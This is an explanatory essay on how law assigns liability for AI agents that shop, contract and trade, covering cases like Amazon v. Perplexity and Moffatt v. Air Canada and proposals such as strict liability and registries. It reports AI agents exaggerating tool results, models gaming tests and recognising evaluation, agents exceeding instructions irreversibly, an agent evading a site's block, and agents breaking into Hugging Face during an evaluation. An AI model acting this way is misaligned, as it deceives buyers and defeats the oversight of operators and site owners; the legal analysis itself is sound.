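A court can make people produce evidence to help it decide who should pay. If an agent wrote Harlow's listing, the manager's lawyer could demand to see the agent's instructions and question the staff who wrote them. Two shops might publish the same false listing, one because its agent misread a catalogue and the other because its owner told the agent to mislead buyers. The manager's software would receive the same data from both shops, but a court can treat their owners differently.

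Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $480, so small losses mostly reach the courts in groups, for example when a regulator brings one case on behalf of thousands of buyers.

### Where the law expects a human

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) explains that many legal rules depend on human traits that an agent may not have. In most negligence cases, a court asks whether someone took as much care as a reasonable person would. A reasonable buyer might skim Harlow's page and miss the seat height. An agent can read the whole page in a second, so perhaps it should have noticed the height. Some scholars have therefore explored a separate standard, the "reasonable robot".

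Most serious crimes also require a guilty mind. Fraud, for instance, requires an intent to deceive. In the study by Tang and colleagues, seller agents exaggerated what their tools returned, although nobody had told them to. If a real company's agent did this, buyers would lose money to a false claim that no person had meant to make.

Kolt describes two ways to deal with this. Lawmakers could define intent for software, or developers could design agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a person did it. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI already use similar wording, referring to the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

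Punishing agents is also difficult. A court could in theory order someone to disable an agent, remove it from a register or take its assets, but Kolt doubts that this would work well. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business, very capable agents may be impossible to disable, and it is unclear whether the threat would change what an agent does. Fines did reduce collusion in a market simulated by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, but a court might rule two years after the operator had replaced the model.

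Courts have some practice with defendants that aren't human. Because a corporation has no mind of its own, courts look at what its staff knew and did. They make it pay money, since it can't go to prison. Kolt calls the law's record with corporations and governments mixed.

### Contracts that no person has read

US contract law has covered automated trading since before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is now law in 49 states. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The manager therefore can't get out of buying Northgate's chairs just because she never saw the order. The drafters' notes treat such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters also thought programs might one day act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt.

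If a person orders 11 chairs instead of 1 and the shop's program gives no chance to correct the error, section 10 of UETA lets the person cancel, provided they report it promptly and haven't used the chairs. This gives shops a legal reason to show a confirmation page. But the section covers errors made by an individual, so if the manager's agent makes the same error, the manager probably has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous.

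An agent may also exceed its instructions. Suppose it orders $3,000 worth of desks from Harlow. A human employee's order would bind the manager only if she had authorised it or led Harlow to believe she had. But if the law treats the agent as a tool, its order may bind her as if she had placed it herself.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. If the agent had shown Harlow a signed mandate for ten chairs, Harlow would find it hard to enforce the order for desks. A mandate can therefore protect the manager in court even when no software enforces it. However, the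 model law has no force until a country enacts it.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. A fault had cut the Quoine exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's trading program fell back on a preset price and sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times its market value. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, found no intention to exploit such a mistake, and held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed steps but is harder to apply to an AI agent whose developers never considered the kind of deal it made.

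Courts have had less trouble with false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Blycha and colleagues cite the case because the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and C$125 in fees. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the case shows that legal action over a few hundred dollars can be worthwhile.

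### Entering a site against its owner's wishes

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case on whether an agent may use a website whose owner objects. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

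Amazon tried to block Perplexity's AI agent with code before it sued. According to Amazon's complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

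The case raised the question of whether an agent needs a site's permission as well as the user's. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a full decision, to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

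On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
3. The user's browser, on the user's own computer, exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.
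4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, and Perplexity isn't.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI assistant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but stresses that it is narrow. The court wrote that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its operator's servers and contacts a shop from there. Meta's Muse runs its own browser, so Meta can't safely assume the ruling covers Muse.

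The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its contracts with customers. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. When the case ended, hiQ owed $500,000 and was under a permanent ban.

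On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law and new technical blocks (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 20 September it began blocking Muse with a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

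In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it still has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

The turn to contract law could hurt customers. If the woman sends Muse to buy a filter from Amazon, she is the one who agreed to Amazon's conditions. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, warns that people could face serious legal risk if they don't check whether each site they visit allows their software. He also thinks a site owner's clearly stated wishes deserve some legal support, and he doesn't expect an easy answer.

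### Code without an owner

In these cases, the courts could identify a company or a user behind the software. Cryptocurrency has produced cases where that was harder.

Financial regulation usually works through companies that handle other people's money. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for fighting financial crime, issued guidance on how this applied to cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues recount that the guidance counted exchangers and administrators as money transmitters, but not users, who hold or spend coins. Money transmitters have to register, keep records and report suspicious payments. The woman whose agent spends her own stablecoins on a test report seems to be a user. A company that collects many customers' coins and has its agents pay sellers with them looks more like a money transmitter.

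Tornado Cash, the set of smart contracts for hiding where coins came from, runs without a company in the middle. The Treasury banned it, and six users challenged the ban in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The law behind the ban let the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own or control them or stop others from using them. The court left any change in the law to Congress. A contract whose developers keep a key that can alter it would be easier for the government to block.

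Prosecutors could still charge the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although his lawyers had argued that he never controlled users' money. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

Another prosecution raised the question of whether tricking bots can be fraud. Some bots look for large buy orders waiting to go through on Ethereum, buy just before them and sell just afterwards at the higher price. According to US prosecutors, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno laid bait for these bots in April 2023. When the bots took it, the brothers used a false signature to see a private batch of transactions early. They then changed the batch, leaving the bots with coins they couldn't sell and taking about $25 million in an attack that lasted about 12 seconds.

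The defence argued that the brothers had broken no rule of the system when they outplayed bots designed to profit at other traders' expense. Prosecutors argued that the false signature was a lie told to take other people's money. The jurors had to decide what the brothers had intended and couldn't agree. The judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a second trial.

### Who should answer for an agent?

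Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to fill the gaps. The table applies four of these proposals to an agent that takes $1,000 for chairs and never delivers them, although nobody told it to cheat.

| Proposal | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the agent itself | The agent refuses to cheat | It breaks the law in ways that tests miss |
| Strict liability | The operator repays the buyer, even if it was careful | The operator has no money or insurance |
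| Registration | The buyer looks up who is responsible and sues them | The agent isn't registered |
| Legal personhood | The buyer sues the agent and takes its assets | The agent's wallet holds only $300 |

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. They also want the law to place duties directly on agents, which wouldn't require giving agents rights. Kolt links the idea to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that people in a healthy legal system treat the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than obeying only to avoid punishment. An agent that treated the law this way would obey it even when nobody was watching, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording.

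Kolt supports the aim but raises several objections. Models often find shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing what it was meant to measure, and they often recognise when someone is testing them. A very capable agent might break the law only in ways that people can't detect. Even perfect obedience may not be enough, because lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. In an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, an agent told to make the "maximum profit legally" might find loopholes that nobody else understands. Many small, lawful decisions can also add up to harm, as when a thousand agents each reserve stock for an hour while they compare prices.

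Under ordinary negligence rules, an operator pays for the harm its agent causes only if the operator was careless. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Suppose an agent earns its operator $25,000 a year and causes $50,000 of harm to others, and a $10,000 monitor would cut that harm to $20,000. If a court considers the monitor sufficient care, an operator that installs it keeps $15,000 under negligence rules, while others bear the remaining $20,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the operator would lose $5,000 with the monitor and $25,000 without it, so it has a financial reason not to run the agent at all.

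| Operator's choice | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent without the monitor | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Run the agent with the monitor | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| Switch the agent off | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, buying the monitor counts as reasonable care, so the operator keeps the agent running and the victims bear the remaining $20,000 in harm. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for that harm too, so it switches the agent off. That is the better result here, because running the agent with the monitor costs $30,000 in total, including the victims' losses, and brings in $25,000. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to decide what a reasonable agent would have done.

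Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful agents unless operators have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people responsible for things they couldn't foresee or control, and that even strict liability for products has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour. Blycha and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Since several agents are known to have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, an operator can hardly call such harm unforeseeable.

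Hadfield and Koh suggest that every agent that makes contracts could be registered to a person or company that is legally accountable for its actions. They point out that firms already have to register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts, which makes others more willing to deal with them. A state could similarly refuse to enforce an unregistered agent's contracts for its operator, while still letting the other side sue. That would give honest operators a reason to register, but would do little to stop a thief who never planned to go to court.

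Registration also doesn't settle which of an agent's actions the registered person should be liable for. If a principal tells an agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which actions the agent was authorized to take. Hadfield and Koh expect that agents will need new liability rules, and perhaps licences to work in fields such as law and finance. They also ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever.

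**Legal personhood.** An agent could instead be a legal person, like a corporation, able to sue and be sued in its own name. Hadfield and Koh note that it would then need assets of its own that a court could seize. The law would have to set a minimum amount, or operators could shift liability for fraud onto agents that can't pay a judgment.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting agents own property and make contracts would encourage useful trade and make people safer. But Kolt fears that agents could use these rights to shape laws in their own favour, as corporations have, particularly since AI systems already help to draft laws and court decisions. People could gradually lose their say in a legal system they no longer understand.

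Strict liability and registration seem the easiest to combine. A register identifies the operator, and strict liability gives the operator a reason to prevent harm. Neither requires a court to work out what an agent intended. The law would still have to require insurance or a deposit to cover damages that an operator can't pay.

### A law that requires limits in code

A legislature or regulator can also require companies to build limits into their software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this in 2010 for US stock brokers, some of whom had let fast-trading customers send orders to an exchange with no checks. Its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these limits itself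 instead of leaving them to the customer, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share brokers, showed what can happen when those controls are inadequate. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician forgot to install new trading software on one of Knight's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that, on the server still running the old software, switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was designed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and send them until the customer's order was filled. But a later change had disabled the part that counted the shares, so the function kept sending orders after that point.

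On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected the account to the orders Knight was sending, and its holdings grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

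The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight's loss was far larger than the fine, which suggests that the fear of losing money wasn't enough to make it check its own controls. A law that requires limits therefore also needs someone to test them before an accident. A similar rule for AI agents might require card companies and wallet providers to cap each operator's spending, whatever limits the operator claims to have set.

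Stablecoins combine code and law. Circle and Tether, the companies that issue the two largest, can block an address from moving its coins. If a dishonest agent's wallet still holds the manager's $1,000, a court can order the issuer to freeze it. A 2025 US law requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to carry out such orders. A freeze comes too late if the agent has already exchanged the coins for a cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze.

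### Clauses that apply when an agent acts

The market access rule covers one industry. Blycha and colleagues propose a general system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. For the chair purchase, their system would work roughly like this:

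1. The manager's firm enters the agent in an independent registry, which ties it to the firm as the responsible legal person.
2. The firm attaches a "smart legal instrument" to the agent, a contract with clauses that a computer can evaluate. A cryptographic link ties the contract to the agent.
3. When the agent tries to place an order, the system evaluates the clauses. Some have a definite answer, such as a spending limit, while others require a judgement about meaning.
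4. A "legal context clause" brings in the legislation and court decisions that apply to the order at that moment.
5. If something goes wrong, the firm can revoke the agent's legal authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

This would give the manager's mandate a clear legal status, and a court would know whom to hold responsible. Stating rules for a machine would still be difficult.

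Blycha and colleagues list several limits, including the drafting of clauses, participants who stay outside the system, and liability that remains under ordinary common law. For example, the manager gains little from registering her agent if Harlow's isn't registered. Blycha and colleagues also leave open who should govern the registry, what legislation the system needs and how to model attacks on it. Empirical testing is still to be done, so there is no evidence yet of how well the system would work.

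A system that applied the law to every action would also make unjust laws harder to change, a problem Kolt discusses in connection with AI-run enforcement. People have often changed such laws by breaking them and defending themselves in court or in public. If software immediately blocks or punishes every breach, nobody gets that chance. This matters a great deal for a law on what people may publish, though little for a limit on office chairs.

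### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it misled people about its safety.

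The claims are about what OpenAI did and said, so the court doesn't have to decide whether an agent can have a guilty mind. But it may have to decide which safeguards were adequate for agents like these. If California wins on that point, other developers will know better what technical limits a court expects, even where no statute lists them.
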